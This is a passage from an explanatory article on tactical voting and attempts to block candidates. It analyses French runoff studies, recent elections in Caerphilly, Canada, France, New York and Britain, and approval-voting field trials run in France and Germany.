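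Most of the loss falls on whichever of the top two is closer to the third candidate on the left–right scale. In 19.2 percent of races, the loss was large enough to elect the candidate the switchers liked least. The defeated candidate was also the Condorcet winner, so a majority of voters would have preferred that candidate to the one who won. The estimate comes from races where the three candidates had different political orientations, the third stood to the left or right of both the others, and the third had little chance of reaching the top two. Pons and Tricaud chose these races so that most switchers would have the same second choice, and the estimate does not apply to all French elections.

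These results count against the view that people fail to block a candidate mainly because they lack information. In 2024, fewer than half of English survey respondents correctly named the two leading parties in their constituency. But French voters had an official count from the previous Sunday, the kind of reliable public information that produces complete desertion in Myatt's model, and many still voted for a candidate who was very unlikely to win.

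Some of these voters may have been thinking about later elections. Pons and Tricaud cite Anagol and Fujiwara's finding that candidates who narrowly finished second were much more likely to stand again and win than those who narrowly finished third. A vote can therefore be useful if it helps a losing candidate finish higher. But a third candidate far behind the top two has little chance of moving up, and the effect on the ideologically closer of the two leaders was just as strong in those races. Other voters may have seen little difference between the top two and so cared little which one won. Left–right positions show which candidate is closer to a voter, but not how strongly the voter prefers that candidate.

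Pons and Tricaud's explanation is that many people vote expressively. In their model, other voters follow a group rule, as in Bouton and Ogden's work, and abandon their favourite if their personal reluctance to do so is low enough. Some of these voters are naive and overlook the expressive voters, so too few of them switch. Others are sophisticated and switch more readily to make up for the expressive and naive voters. The Condorcet winner loses when there are too few sophisticated voters.

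In the example of the hundred voters, 16 of B's 25 supporters, or 64 percent, have to switch to A to stop C. At the German rate of 35 percent, about nine would switch and C would win by 45 to 39. At the British rate of 39 percent, about ten would switch and C would still win. Tactical voting at the rates researchers usually find can decide a close race, but it is not enough for a majority as evenly divided as this one to stop C.

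It may therefore be easier to reduce the number of candidates than to persuade their supporters. Pons and Tricaud note that third candidates who stay in the second round when their parties have no withdrawal agreement seem to value competing more than influencing who wins. In a policy note, Pons, Tricaud and Mcintyre (2019) recommend that similar parties agree to limit how many candidates they field. Several French parties did this between the two rounds in 2024.

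Withdrawal also has limits, because loyal supporters don't switch to another candidate. If B withdrew and only 45.5 percent of B's supporters voted for A, A would get about 41 votes and C would still win with 45. If 72.7 percent did, A would get about 48 and win. In a real race, some of B's supporters would also vote for C, so A would need a larger share of the rest.

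## Recent attempts to block a candidate

Polls and campaign appeals from recent contests add to the official results by showing what voters knew about the race and whom campaigners asked them to back. Even together, these sources don't show how people would have voted if nobody had been trying to block a candidate. A party's collapse can look like mass tactical voting when many of its supporters have come to prefer someone else.

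### Caerphilly, October 2025

The Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, held a by-election in Caerphilly on 23 October 2025 after the death of its Labour member, Hefin David. David had won the seat in 2021 with 46 percent of the vote, 18 points ahead of Plaid Cymru, the centre-left Welsh nationalist party. Reform UK had taken 2 percent. Eight candidates stood in the by-election, and each voter marked one name. A Survation poll put Reform narrowly ahead a week before the vote, according to LabourList's *Labour on course for distant third place in Caerphilly by-election, poll shows* (2025). An earlier Find Out Now projection had put Plaid in front, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru lead ahead of Caerphilly by-election* (2025). The result column comes from the Senedd's *Election results for Caerphilly*.

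| Party | Find Out Now, early September | Survation, 16 October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid Cymru | 35% | 38% | 47.4% |
| Reform UK | 29% | 42% | 36.0% |
| Labour | 24% | 12% | 11.0% |
| Conservatives | – | 4% | 2.0% |
| Greens | – | 3% | 1.5% |
| Liberal Democrats | – | 1% | 1.5% |

Plaid had been asking Labour supporters to switch since September, when its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, called the contest a "straight fight" with Reform (BBC, *Labour by-election vote boosts Reform, says Plaid*). After Survation's poll, Plaid's Delyth Jewell said people considering Labour, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens "must now give their backing to Plaid ..." (Nation.Cymru, *Plaid Cymru urges progressive voters to unite in Caerphilly to block Reform*, 2025). Labour did not stand aside, and a Labour source dismissed constituency polls as unreliable.

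Many observers thought the appeal had worked. Luke Tryl of the polling group More in Common called the result progressive tactical voting to block Reform, according to PoliticsHome's *Plaid Cymru Beats Reform UK In Caerphilly By-Election*. Lockwood (2025), in *Could tactical voting block Reform in future elections?*, pointed to the tiny votes for the smaller parties, reports from the count of habitual Conservatives voting Plaid, and a rise in turnout from 44 to 50.4 percent. The rise in turnout is the weakest evidence, because the extra voters may have come out to block Reform but may equally have been Plaid supporters who stayed at home in 2021.

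Canvassers also told the Spectator's James Heale that some Conservatives were backing Plaid to stop Nigel Farage, while some Labour voters were backing Reform because they opposed Welsh nationalism. If both reports are right, some people voted to block Reform and others to block Plaid, and Plaid gained only the difference between the two groups.

Plaid won by 3,848 votes, so tactical votes for Plaid decided the contest only if they came from at least 3,849 people, nearly a quarter of its voters, whose favourite was neither Plaid nor Reform. Labour, the Conservatives, the Greens and the Liberal Democrats together lost about four points between Survation's poll and the result. Without those four points, Plaid would still have had about 43 percent, more than Reform. Tactical voting in the last week could therefore have decided the contest only if the poll was also wrong about the smaller parties.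 This comparison does not capture people who had already switched to Plaid for tactical reasons before the poll.

The next Senedd election, in May 2026, is a partial test of how many Labour supporters were only lending their votes. It used proportional representation in new, larger six-member constituencies, so a vote for a third party was less likely to be wasted. *Senedd Election 2026* (Hayman and Jenkins, 2026) gives the results for the constituency that contains Caerphilly.

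| Party | Caerphilly by-election, October 2025 | Wider constituency, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaid Cymru | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Reform UK | 36.0% | 34.3% |
| Labour | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Conservatives, Greens and Liberal Democrats together | 5.1% | 10.1% |

Labour's share didn't recover. If thousands of Labour supporters had voted Plaid only to stop Reform, some of them should have returned once that reason was weaker. The three smaller parties gained about the five points that Plaid lost, as would be expected if their supporters had voted tactically in October. The comparison is rough, because the new constituency also includes Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, and because the by-election itself may have convinced Labour supporters that Plaid was the better party to back in future. Most likely, Plaid would have won anyway and tactical votes enlarged its majority.

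Researchers in Wales mostly favour that kind of explanation. In *Can we use a by-election result to predict the future*, Larner attributes the result to the record unpopularity of the Labour governments in Cardiff and London, and finds that voters were moving within political blocs, from Labour to Plaid and from the Conservatives to Reform. Survey data from May 2026 fit this account. Larner and McAllister (2026) report in *The Senedd election result* that only about 10 percent of Labour's 2021 voters went to Reform, while large numbers moved to Plaid. But they also think people were voting against a party as much as for one, so even the voters may have found it hard to tell realignment from blocking.

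Davies, in *Cracks in the Stonehenge of Welsh Politics*, objects that Labour figures used tactical voting to play down their defeat. Labour had an interest in this explanation because a party that loses voters to tactical voting can expect them back. An article in LabourList (2025), for example, stressed voters' "tactical motivation". Plaid had an interest in the opposite explanation, that people voted for it because they supported it.

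Whiteley (2025) offers another rival explanation in *Why did the polls get the Caerphilly Senedd by-election wrong?* Support for Reform rises with the share of people who call themselves English, and in Caerphilly only 4 percent do, against 9 percent across Wales. Whiteley also notes that small constituency polls have a poor record, so Reform may never have been ahead. The doubt about the poll is reasonable, but national identity explains less than it seems to, since Reform's 34.3 percent in the wider constituency in May was five points above its share across Wales.

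Voting to block a party could also backfire in the proportional election. Officials divided each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and gave the six seats to the six largest results. Reform's share divided by three was 11.4 percent, just above Labour's 11.1, so Reform took the last seat and Labour took none. Larner and McAllister calculate that Labour was 246 votes short. A few hundred Labour supporters who voted Plaid to keep Reform out would have denied Reform that seat by voting Labour instead.

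### Canada, April 2025

In Canada's election on 28 April 2025, supporters of the New Democrats, the party to the left of the governing Liberals, may have voted Liberal to keep the Conservatives out of power.

| Party | Vote, 2021 | Vote, 2025 | Seats, 2021 | Seats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 32.6% | 43.8% | 160 | 169 |
| Conservatives | 33.7% | 41.3% | 119 | 144 |
| New Democrats | 17.8% | 6.3% | 25 | 7 |
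| Bloc Québécois | 7.6% | 6.3% | 32 | 22 |

The Liberals gained 11 points and the New Democrats lost 11.5. At the start of January, the Conservatives had led the polls by more than 20 points, with the Liberals not far ahead of the New Democrats. Then Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister, Mark Carney replaced him, and President Trump threatened Canada with tariffs and talked of annexing it. By the time Carney called the election in March, the Liberals were level with the Conservatives or slightly ahead, and the New Democrats had already lost about half their support.

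Liberal campaigners told New Democrats that only a Liberal government could keep the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, out of office, and websites such as SmartVoting recommended a candidate in each constituency. The New Democrats did not stand aside. By the end of the campaign their leader, Jagmeet Singh, was asking for enough seats to influence a Liberal government, and he finished third in his own constituency.

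The timing is consistent with tactical voting, since a Conservative victory had become more alarming and the Liberals had become able to prevent it. But the same events could have changed which party people preferred. A New Democrat who disliked Trudeau and decided that Carney was the best person to deal with Trump was not voting tactically by choosing the Liberals. The Liberals gained about as many points as the New Democrats lost, but this doesn't show that the votes moved directly from one party to the other, because the Conservatives also gained 7.6 points.

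Local results are more informative. A voter who wanted to block the Conservatives should have left the New Democrats only where another party had a better chance of beating the Conservatives. Instead, the New Democrats lost support almost everywhere, and the Conservatives took several of their seats. In Nanaimo–Ladysmith, on Vancouver Island, the Conservative won with about 35 percent, while the Liberal, the sitting New Democrat and a Green former member split almost all the rest. The shift to the Liberals helped create this divided majority.

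Many of the voters who switched to the Liberals must therefore have either preferred them or been thinking about who would become prime minister and overlooked the local race. The second group were trying to block the Conservatives but helped elect one in seats like Nanaimo–Ladysmith.

### France, July 2024

In the 2024 French parliamentary election, parties rather than voters did most of the coordinating. The National Rally, Marine Le Pen's far-right party, and its allies won 33 percent of the vote in the first round on 30 June and led in nearly 300 of the 577 constituencies. The New Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, took 28 percent, and President Macron's centrist alliance took just over 20 percent.

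Turnout was unusually high, at 67 percent, so a candidate could reach the second round with about 19 percent of the votes cast. More than 300 constituencies had three or more qualified candidates. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the most prominent figure on the left, announced that evening that his party's candidates would withdraw wherever they were third and the National Rally was first. Macron's prime minister, Gabriel Attal, asked third-placed centrists to do the same. More than 200 candidates withdrew over the next two days, more from the left than from the centre, leaving fewer than 100 contests with three or more candidates. The centre's leaders disagreed about whether to support Mélenchon's candidates, and the conservative Republicans gave their voters no instruction.

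On the night of the first round, the pollster Ipsos expected the National Rally and its allies to win between 230 and 280 seats, with 289 needed for a majority. Two days before the second round, once the withdrawals were known, it expected them to win 175 to 205. The party and its allies won 143, behind the left with about 180 and the centre with about 160, although they had the largest share of the second-round vote, at 37 percent.

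The fall in the projections is good evidence that the withdrawals mattered, because the first-round votes had already been cast and the candidates' decisions were the main thing that changed that week. The size of their effect is less certain. After a first round, pollsters have to guess how people will vote in contests they have barely surveyed, and their final projection was also too high. Newspapers also spent the week reporting offensive remarks by National Rally candidates, which might have lost the party votes regardless of who stood against it.

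For the withdrawals to work, voters also had to switch to the remaining candidate. Ipsos's second-round survey found that where a centrist faced the National Rally, about seven in ten of those who had voted for the left in the first round voted for the centrist, and hardly any for the National Rally. Where a left-wing candidate faced the National Rally, a little over half of centrist voters backed the left when its candidate was a Socialist, Green or Communist, and a little over four in ten did when the candidate was from Mélenchon's party. Most of the others abstained or spoiled their ballots.

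Strictly speaking, these votes were not tactical, because only two candidates remained, and voters did not need a poll to identify the challenger. The withdrawals avoided a problem that Pons and Tricaud found in earlier French elections, where third candidates who stayed in kept most of their support. Blocking a candidate still depends on whether the withdrawn candidate's supporters are willing to vote for the challenger, and the figures for Mélenchon's party show how much that willingness varies.

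### New York City, November 2025

After Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, his opponents tried to unite behind Andrew Cuomo, the former governor he had beaten. Cuomo and the sitting mayor, Eric Adams, were running as independents, and Curtis Sliwa was the Republican nominee. The city's primaries let voters rank candidates, but in the general election each voter marks one name.

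In September a Quinnipiac University poll gave Mamdani 45 percent, Cuomo 23, Sliwa 15 and Adams 12. Adams withdrew at the end of the month and later endorsed Cuomo. Quinnipiac's next poll had Mamdani on 46, Cuomo on 33 and Sliwa still on 15, which suggests that most of Adams's supporters had moved to Cuomo. Cuomo and Sliwa together now had more support than Mamdani, and donors and politicians urged Sliwa to leave the race as well, but he refused. On the eve of the election, President Trump told Republicans that a vote for Sliwa was a vote for Mamdani.

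| Candidate | Quinnipiac, late October | Result, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Zohran Mamdani | 43% | 50.8% |
| Andrew Cuomo | 33% | 41.3% |
| Curtis Sliwa | 14% | 7.0% |

Sliwa's share of the vote was half what the last Quinnipiac poll had shown. He won about 312,000 votes as the Republican nominee in 2021 but only about 154,000 this time, with almost twice the turnout. Many Republicans therefore deserted their party's candidate for Cuomo, a lifelong Democrat, which is hard to explain unless they wanted to stop Mamdani. Some may have thought Cuomo the better candidate, since Sliwa had never held office and had little chance even in a normal year. The polls may also have overstated Sliwa's support.

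Mamdani would have won even if every Sliwa voter had switched to Cuomo, because Cuomo and Sliwa's combined share was 48.3 percent. Approval voting could have stopped Mamdani only if some of his voters had also approved Cuomo. Mamdani's opponents turned out to be a minority, although it was reasonable to think they were a divided majority when he was polling in the mid-forties before the vote.

Some of that majority may also have come from blocking votes. Cuomo had resigned as governor in 2021 after several women accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied, and a voter who was unenthusiastic about Mamdani could have supported him to keep Cuomo out. When an attempt to unite against one candidate is well publicised, that candidate's reluctant supporters also learn that the race is close.

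### British by-elections in 2026

Caerphilly's voters had a poll showing two contenders, but in the Manchester constituency of Gorton and Denton in February 2026, Labour and the Greens each claimed to be the only party that could stop Reform. The Greens' Hannah Spencer won with 41 percent of the vote and a majority of 4,402, according to the Institute for Government. Reform came second with about 29 percent and Labour third with about 25. Deo (2026), in *Blocking the Path*, a report for the anti-racist campaign group HOPE not hate, says that tactical voting websites mostly recommended the Greens, but that some voters who wanted to block Reform could not tell whom to back. The Greens won despite this confusion because Reform's share was low enough that they did not need most of Labour's voters.

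The result in Makerfield, near Wigan, was far more lopsided. Labour's candidate was Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, who hoped to replace Keir Starmer as prime minister and needed a seat in Parliament to do so. According to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Cruises To Victory In Crucial Makerfield By-Election* (2026), polls had suggested a closer contest. UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* gives the official figures.

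| Party | Share | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 54.8% | +9.6 |
| Reform UK | 34.5% | +2.7 |
| Restore Britain | 6.8% | +6.8 |
| Conservatives | 2.2% | −8.7 |
| Greens | 0.7% | −3.7 |
| Liberal Democrats | 0.4% | −6.4 |

The Greens and the Liberal Democrats both stood but lost ten points between them, about as much as Labour gained. Some of their supporters probably voted tactically, and the parties' near disappearance looks like the complete desertion that Duverger's law predicts. But Burnham was a popular local politician about to become prime minister, which explains the shift equally well, and people who wanted him in Downing Street were not voting for a second choice. Tactical votes did not decide the seat, because Labour would have won by 45 percent to 34.5 even without its gain in vote share.

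Restore Britain, a party to the right of Reform, took 6.8 percent. Reform would still have lost with all of those votes, so a divided right does not explain the result either.

Two other by-elections that June, both in Scotland, had little to do with blocking Reform. The Scottish National Party held Arbroath and Broughty Ferry with 41.2 percent, ahead of the Conservatives on 19.0 and Reform on 18.3, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Arbroath and Broughty Ferry*. Deo found no evidence of tactical voting there. In Aberdeen South the Conservatives beat the Scottish National Party by 50 percent to 29, and Deo thinks some of the Conservative votes may have been tactical votes against the nationalists.

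Farage resigned as the member for Clacton in July 2026 amid scrutiny of his finances and stood again in the by-election, which the main parties boycotted, according to Holyrood's *Farage wins Clacton by-election in vote boycotted by main parties* (2026). He won on 13 August with 63.3 percent of the vote. Count Binface, a satirical candidate played by the comedian Jon Harvey, came second with 26.9 percent, and another 32 candidates shared the rest, as UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Clacton on 13 August 2026* shows. The main parties offered no common candidate, so they were not trying to block Farage. A majority of Clacton's voters chose other candidates in 2024, but the by-election, with a turnout of 44 percent, doesn't show how a single serious challenger would have done.

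### Seat projections and voting advice

Forecasters now estimate how many seats tactical voting might change at the next British general election. Most use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates how different kinds of people intend to vote from a large national survey, then applies the results to each constituency's mix of people. The method can estimate preferences even in places with few respondents, but the modeller has to assume how many people will switch their votes tactically, and where, because those votes have not yet been cast.

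Assumptions about tactical voting can affect a forecast more than the survey behind it. Full Fact's *Is Reform UK on course for the ‘biggest landslide’ in history?* (2025) reports that in October 2025 some newspapers said Reform was on course for a record majority, but the forecast they used came in two versions, and only the one without tactical voting supported the claim.

*Tactical voting could slash Reform to 62 seats* (Connor, 2026) describes a September 2026 model by Survation and 38 Degrees, a progressive campaign group. In the model, Reform would win 153 seats if people voted for their current favourites, and 62 if those willing to vote tactically did so. Labour would rise from 272 to 319. Of more than 8,000 survey respondents, four in ten supported a party outside the expected top two in their constituency and said they would consider a tactical vote. About half of these, or around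 18 percent of the electorate by Survation's estimate, said they would lend their vote to the stronger challenger.

The lower figure for Reform is better read as an upper limit on the effect of tactical voting than as a forecast. Eggers and Vivyan estimate that about 15 percent of British voters vote tactically, and people find it easier to tell a pollster they would switch than to do so. In the model, willing switchers also vote for the right local challenger, whom many voters cannot identify. Some of the switches would be politically awkward. In Newark, Labour supporters would have to vote Conservative to defeat Robert Jenrick, who left the Conservatives for Reform.

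In the scenario, tactical voting also raises Reform's vote share in some seats, which a headline about blocking Reform leaves out. In Bassetlaw, Labour rises from 32 to 40 percent and Reform from 35 to 40, presumably because some people on the right also back the stronger local candidate. Labour becomes the favourite, but with only a 58 percent chance of winning.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. In August, Deo used Survation's projections to identify 199 seats that Reform was expected to win only because its opponents were divided. By September, Survation's baseline gave Reform 153 seats in total. A voter choosing a challenger in 2026 for an election that could be three years away would have little evidence to base the choice on.

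The number of people who oppose a party is a poor guide to how many will vote tactically against it. More in Common (2026) found that nearly four in ten Britons would vote against Reform if they could, but cautioned that this does not translate directly into tactical voting. In Deo's survey, about two-thirds of those who would be unhappy with a Reform government said they would vote tactically for a named party if it were the only one that could beat Reform locally, though fewer would do so for the Conservatives. Respondents were told which party could beat Reform, which voters usually do not know.

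Groups that advise people to vote tactically have a reason to claim that it works, because people are more likely to switch if they believe that others will. Plaid Cymru's appeals in Caerphilly, Liberal appeals in Canada and reports by campaign groups such as HOPE not hate and 38 Degrees all present switching as decisive. Deo is more candid about advice websites than their promoters tend to be. Millions of people consulted the sites before the 2024 British election, but there is little evidence that they changed votes. Most sites recommended the Greens in Gorton and Denton, where the Greens won, but the sites may have influenced voters or may just have been right about the race.

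### How much unity blocking took

A disliked candidate's share of the vote determines how united the opposition has to be. If the candidate has 36 percent, the others have 64, and the leading challenger needs more than 36/64 of their votes, or about 56 percent, to win. The table applies this to the single-seat contests and also includes Runcorn and Helsby, where Reform beat Labour by six votes in May 2025.

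| Contest | Share of the candidate to be blocked | Share of the remaining votes the challenger needed | Share the challenger got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Denton | 29% | 40% | 57% |
| Makerfield | 35% | 53% | 84% |
| Caerphilly | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| Runcorn and Helsby | 39% | 63% | 63% |
| New York City | 51% | Impossible | 84% |
| Clacton | 63% | Impossible | 73% |

The last column counts everyone who voted for the challenger, including those whose first choice was the challenger, so it does not measure the rate of tactical voting. In the hundred-voter example, where C has 45 percent, A needs more than 82 percent of the other votes to win. Only Burnham and Cuomo had that much support among opponents of the candidate being blocked, and Burnham didn't need that much to win.

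An obvious challenger made it easier for voters to unite against a candidate, but was neither necessary nor sufficient. Caerphilly, Makerfield and New York each had one by polling day, and Gorton and Denton did not. Voters usually identify the challenger by looking at who holds the seat, but this has become less reliable. The Nuffield Politics Research Centre observes that when the left divides, Labour can lose its place as the default alternative to the right even in seats it holds, as seems to have happened in Caerphilly. Canadian New Democrats in seats their party held faced the opposite problem, because the Liberal seemed the obvious choice based on the national race but was weaker locally.

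Voters in a British general election would face both difficulties across 650 seats. Cardiff University's *General Election Voting Intention* notes that voters in the Welsh valleys may not know whether Labour or Plaid is better placed against Reform in Westminster elections, even after the Caerphilly by-election, and that there is no constituency-level data to help them. By-elections attract journalists, canvassers and sometimes pollsters to a single seat, so voters can probably coordinate better in them than in a general election, when every seat votes on the same day.

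Withdrawal does not require any of this information, but a candidate has to give up the race. French parties had an official first-round count to decide who should withdraw, and each side could see the other withdrawing in return in neighbouring constituencies. Sliwa could not make such a bargain because only one office was at stake. Withdrawing would have gained him nothing except the defeat of a worse opponent, and he did not accept that Cuomo was much better.

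## Approval ballots tried beside official elections

The returns from Caerphilly and New York show one name per voter and omit any other candidates that voter would have accepted. Since 2002, researchers in France and Germany have collected this missing information by running an unofficial vote next to the official one. After casting their official ballot, voters can go to another booth and fill in an approval ballot.

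Jean-François Laslier, Karine Van der Straeten and two colleagues ran the first large trial on 21 April 2002, during the first round of the French presidential election. In that round each voter votes for one candidate, and the top two go through to a runoff unless one wins a majority. The trial took place in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in Orsay, a university town near Paris. The team wrote to every registered voter a week beforehand, and on the day they copied the official procedure, including the envelopes and the locked ballot box. Baujard and Igersheim (2010), in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, describe this trial and their own in 2007, which covered six polling stations in Cigné, Louvigny and Illkirch-Graffenstaden.

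Alós-Ferrer and Granić, in *Approval Voting in Germany*, report similar trials in Messel, a small town in Hesse, during the January 2008 state election, and at six polling stations in Konstanz during the September 2009 federal election. Participants there filled in two approval ballots, one for the candidate vote and one for the list vote.

| Trial | Participants | Share of the stations' voters who took part | Average approvals per ballot |
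|---|---|---|---|
| Gy and Orsay, 2002 | 2,597 | 77.6% | 3.15 of 16 candidates |
| Cigné, Louvigny and Illkirch, 2007 | 2,836 | 61.6% | 2.23 of 12 candidates |
| Messel, 2008 | 967 | 50.7% | 1.86 of 8 candidates, 2.25 of 17 parties |
| Konstanz, 2009 | 1,431 | 49.7% | 2.56 parties |

The Konstanz average comes from *The German approval-voting studies 2008-2009*, a page on a site that campaigns for range voting. In France, 33 of the 5,433 participants in the first two trials spoiled their ballots, so the ballots were evidently easy to fill in. Participation was highest in the villages, where neighbours could see who took part, and reached 92 percent in Gy.

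Voters approved a single candidate on 11 percent of ballots in 2002 and 26 percent in 2007. Baujard and Igersheim found that many of the single approvals in 2007 went to Nicolas Sarkozy, the only candidate of the mainstream right that year. His supporters had no similar candidate to approve as well, whereas conservatives in 2002 had several to choose from. The share of single approvals is therefore a poor measure of tactical voting, because it also depends on who is standing.

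The French trials continued under the name "Voter Autrement" (voting differently). They had 2,340 participants in 2012, according to the dataset *Voter Autrement 2012* (2025), and 6,358 in five cities in 2017, according to *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* (Bouveret, Blanch and colleagues, 2019). Enthusiasm seems to have faded since. *Voter Autrement 2022* (Igersheim, 2022) reports that 48.9 percent of voters at the Strasbourg polling stations took part in 2022, compared with about 60 percent in 2017.

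### Which candidates gained

The researchers adjusted the local ballots to represent France as a whole and estimated how approval voting might have changed the national result. The table gives their estimates for the main candidates and two Greens, with each candidate's place in brackets.

| Candidate | Official first round | Estimated approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **2002** | | |
| Jacques Chirac, conservative | 19.9% (1st) | 36.7% (1st) |
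| Jean-Marie Le Pen, far right | 16.9% (2nd) | 25.1% (4th) |
| Lionel Jospin, Socialist | 16.2% (3rd) | 32.9% (2nd) |
| François Bayrou, centrist | 6.8% (4th) | 27.1% (3rd) |
| Noël Mamère, Green | 5.2% (7th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| **2007** | | |
| Nicolas Sarkozy, conservative | 31.2% (1st) | 35.9% (3rd) |
| Ségolène Royal, Socialist | 25.9% (2nd) | 41.6% (2nd) |
| François Bayrou, centrist | 18.8% (3rd) | 42.8% (1st) |
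| Jean-Marie Le Pen, far right | 10.4% (4th) | 13.9% (7th) |
| Dominique Voynet, Green | 1.6% (8th) | 16.6% (5th) |

The 2002 election is a well-known failure to block a candidate. The left split its votes among several candidates, Le Pen beat Jospin to the runoff by 0.7 points, and Chirac then won with 82 percent. Jospin would have been well ahead of Le Pen on the estimated approvals. But approval voting did not hurt Le Pen everywhere. In Gy, where almost everybody took part, Le Pen came second with 33 percent of approvals and Jospin third with 24.

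Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2013) report in *Vote par approbation, vote par note* that the 2012 trial also ranked the candidates differently from the official vote, even after corrections for who took part. In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and Lebon (2020) interpret the 2017 approvals as a sign that barriers between political camps were weakening, including those between traditional and populist parties.

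The candidate vote in Messel allows a direct comparison of approval voting with first past the post.

| Party | Official vote for its candidate | Approvals for its candidate | Official list vote | Approvals for the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 45.9% | 58.0% | 38.9% | 53.8% |
| Christian Democrats | 37.9% | 41.8% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| Free Democrats | 6.0% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
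| Greens | 4.5% | 31.4% | 7.0% | 36.1% |

The Social Democrat won either way. The Green and Free Democratic candidates each got about a third fewer votes than their party lists, close to the 35 percent desertion rate that Spenkuch estimated for Germany. Most of the drop looks tactical rather than a result of the candidates being less popular than their parties, since the Green candidate had only 13 percent fewer approvals than the party and the Free Democrat 7 percent fewer. The comparison is rough, because all the numbers come from one small town and, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2015) note in *Political Space Representations with Approval Data*, people often approved a candidate but not the candidate's party, or the reverse.

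Alós-Ferrer and Granić also think fear of wasting a vote explains why small parties did much better on approvals than in the official list vote. This is less convincing for the Greens and the Free Democrats, because both cleared the 5 percent threshold for seats, so a list vote for either would have counted. Most of their extra approvals probably came from people who liked them second best. Of the 347 people who approved the Greens, 266 also approved the Social Democrats. When Hesse voted again a year later, the Social Democrats lost 15.3 points in Messel, while the Greens gained 7.9 and the Free Democrats 7.4.

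The argument fits the tiny parties better. The Family Party took 0.2 percent of the official list vote and 9.6 percent of approvals. But some voters had never noticed such parties. Several told the researchers that they never read to the end of the official ballot, and some thought the "Hessian Pirates" were a joke, although they had handed in a ballot listing that party minutes earlier.

In Konstanz, approval voting would have changed the winner. The Greens came third in the official list vote at the six polling stations with 20.1 percent, behind the Christian Democrats on 28.6 and the Social Democrats on 21.9. But 58.1 percent of participants approved the Greens, 47.4 percent the Social Democrats and 41.5 percent the Christian Democrats. Konstanz is a university city, so these results are weak evidence about Germany as a whole.

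### From approvals back to official votes

Identifying tactical votes requires knowing both the official vote and the approval ballot of the same person. The first French trials were anonymous and did not link the two. Laslier (2009), in *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections*, therefore considers these trials poorly suited to studying individual behaviour and describes a statistical substitute.

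The model assumes that people vote only for candidates they approve. Each candidate has a "lever", a number that measures how well the candidate turns approvals into votes. The chance that somebody votes for a candidate they approve is that candidate's lever divided by the sum of the levers of all the candidates they approve. In 2002 the levers were 0.73 for Jospin, 0.43 for Jean-Pierre Chevènement, a left-wing former minister, and 0.39 for Mamère. Under the model, somebody who approved just these three had a 47 percent chance of voting for Jospin, 28 percent for Chevènement and 25 percent for Mamère.

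Laslier concludes that many people who approved Jospin voted for Chevènement, which may have been the main direct cause of Jospin's defeat. Opinion polls had shown Jospin reaching the runoff, so these voters had little reason to think he needed their votes.

Royal's lever in 2007 was far higher than those of the smaller left-wing candidates, which Baujard and Igersheim interpret as a sign of substantial tactical voting for her. Many people may also simply have liked her best. Participants graded each candidate 0, 1 or 2 on the same sheet as their approvals, and 72 percent of those who approved Royal gave her the top grade. No other left-wing candidate got the top grade from more than 54 percent of their approvers, so real preference must explain at least part of the difference.

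Baujard and Lebon (2022), in *Not-so-strategic voters*, used the 2017 trial to study tactical voting and found that less than 7 percent of votes cast were insincere tactical votes. Voters who had to choose between supporting their favourite and influencing the result were twice as likely to support their favourite. About one in three therefore abandoned their favourite, much as in the German and British studies, even though the French were voting in the first round of a two-round election and not under first past the post.

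The 2022 studies collected more of the information needed. In Strasbourg, 867 of the 933 participants also said how they had voted officially. *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, documents an online survey of 1,972 people in the ten days up to the first round. They filled in an approval ballot, said whom they intended to vote for, and rated each candidate from 0 to 20. These ratings can reveal both tactical official votes and approval ballots on which someone approved one candidate but not another they rated higher.

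### Correcting for who took part

Taking part is voluntary, and some groups volunteer more than others. In Orsay in 2002, the participation rate was 67 percent at the polling station where Le Pen did best and 84 percent at the one where he did worst. Laslier and Van der Straeten inferred that few Le Pen voters had taken part, so the raw ballots would understate his approvals.

To make the correction, the researchers use the levers to estimate how likely each candidate's voters were to approve every other candidate, then apply those rates to the official national result. Laslier himself calls this far from satisfactory with so few polling stations. In 2007, for example, the estimated levers were 1 for Sarkozy and less than 0.005 for Bayrou and Royal. This would mean that less than 1 percent of people who approved both Sarkozy and Bayrou voted for Bayrou, which is hard to believe.

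This matters for the main result, that Bayrou would have won. Sarkozy took about 34 percent of the official vote at the six stations, but 43 percent of participants approved him. The model counts nearly all 1,216 participants who approved him as Sarkozy voters, which implies that his voters were over-represented. If participants were typical of voters at the stations, about 260 of the 1,216 voted for someone else, which is plausible because 588 of the 1,216 also approved Bayrou.

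The correction also leaves Sarkozy's national approvals only 4.7 points above his official share, but the gap was 7 to 13 points in each of the three towns. A similar gap nationally would have given him 39 to 44 percent, about level with Bayrou and Royal. Bayrou got the most approvals across the six stations, 1,340 to Sarkozy's 1,216 and Royal's 1,176, but did not come first in any of the three towns. The 2007 trial is good evidence that Bayrou's support was much broader than the official vote suggested, but weak evidence that he would have won.

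Researchers who know how participants voted can use a simpler correction. If a candidate's voters make up 30 percent of a sample but 15 percent of the country, each of their ballots counts half. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) reweights online ballots this way to match the official results. Online samples badly need this correction. The open website in 2017, for example, attracted 37,739 people, partly through academic mailing lists and party activists, according to *Voter Autrement 2017 for French Presidential Election* (2018). But reweighting corrects only the balance between candidates' supporters. If the Le Pen voters who volunteer approve of more candidates than those who stay away, the error remains.

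The 2022 survey of 1,972 people avoids some of this by recruiting a sample that matches the population, as does *Votare Altrimenti 2022* (Marsilio 2026), an Italian survey of 1,021 people. But neither survey was done at a polling station, where participants have just cast a real vote.

### Ballots that do not count

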